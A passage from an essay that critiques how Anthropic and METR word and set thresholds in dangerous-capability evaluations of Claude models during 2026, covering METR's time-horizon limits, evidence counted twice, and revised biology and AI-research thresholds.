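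The wording is still inconsistent. Anthropic formally concludes that Opus 4.6 "does not cross" the threshold, which readers will take to mean that the capability was shown to be absent. Later in the same document, Anthropic describes "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult", which means that the capability was not shown to be absent. The second description matches the evidence, and the conclusion should have used it.

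### Judgements without an upper bound

To show where a model's abilities stop, testers need tasks that it reliably fails. METR was running short of these by the spring of 2026. One of its measures is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

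In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. METR stated that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5" with these tasks and would need harder ones. It judged the model "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

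This wording separates the test result from the opinion, so a reader can see that the tests did not rule out the capability. The reasons given for the opinion are less convincing. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task, but human researchers make both mistakes and still finish their projects. METR also thought the model was a roughly normal improvement over earlier ones, which is reassuring only if those models were well short of the dangerous capability.

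People who quote a qualified judgement can leave out its qualifications. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reported that "external testing" by METR was consistent with its own view that AI was speeding up its research in line with current trends. But METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's own tests were few and played a supporting role. A reader who treats the two assessments as independent would count much of the same evidence twice.

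Later that month, in its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) warned that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. An assessor who cites such a summary as proof that a model is below a threshold is therefore claiming something METR did not try to verify.

In its November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step above the previous version on tasks with checkable answers. METR was "uncertain, but [thought] it's unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research. This wording is clear that nobody has shown that the model lacks the ability. But "unlikely" could mean 2% or 40%, the same fault that METR had found in Anthropic's survey. Readers would have learned much more from a rough range.

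Harder tests would help, but they are slow to build because someone has to establish how difficult each task is. If a project takes an expert a month, trying it out on three experts takes three months of skilled work. Models keep improving in the meantime. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

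### Moving the threshold

A developer can also change the level at which it considers a model dangerous. Anthropic did this in one of its biology tests for Opus 4.6, in which experts used the model to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Graders counted the critical mistakes, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but it lowered the figure to 1.8 after experts helped it judge how many mistakes would still stop someone in a real laboratory.

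The new threshold made no difference to the result for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 critical mistakes. It could matter for a later model, because an average of 3 would have been a warning under the old threshold but rules out the danger under the new one. Anthropic disclosed both thresholds, so readers can apply either.

The August 2026 Risk Report updated two broader thresholds, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and regularly criticizes developers' safety claims, says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the thresholds changed from simple statements to more detailed ones. A more detailed threshold can be easier to test, and Anthropic had complained in February that parts of the old ones were inherently uncertain or needed better ways to measure them. But if a developer redefines a threshold just as its models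 approach it, readers need to know whether the models had crossed the old one.

Outside experts could not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is useful only if a model crosses it before becoming dangerous, so crossing it does not show that catastrophe is near.

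Part of the dispute is over how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR later examined the question with access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup.

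The two estimates measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Suppose AI caused 60% of the increase in the rate of progress. If the rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.6 times its earlier level. If it has tripled, AI alone would have raised it to 2.2 times. A threshold set at a doubling due to AI would fall between these figures, so the verdict would be "inconclusive".

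Outsiders can't easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that could help its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree.

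In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the threshold for automated research. The objection rests on METR's estimate, which Mowshowitz gives as about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. The estimate is a good reason to doubt a claim of "shown absent", but its range is too wide to support "shown present".

On biology, Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the higher threshold, but asks what result would have shown that it did. In one exercise, teams of experts used the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without knowing what results would count as crossing the threshold, a reader can't tell whether 15 days was close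 to the limit or far below it. Before it tests the next model, Anthropic could publish how many days and what feasibility score would make it apply the stricter safeguards.
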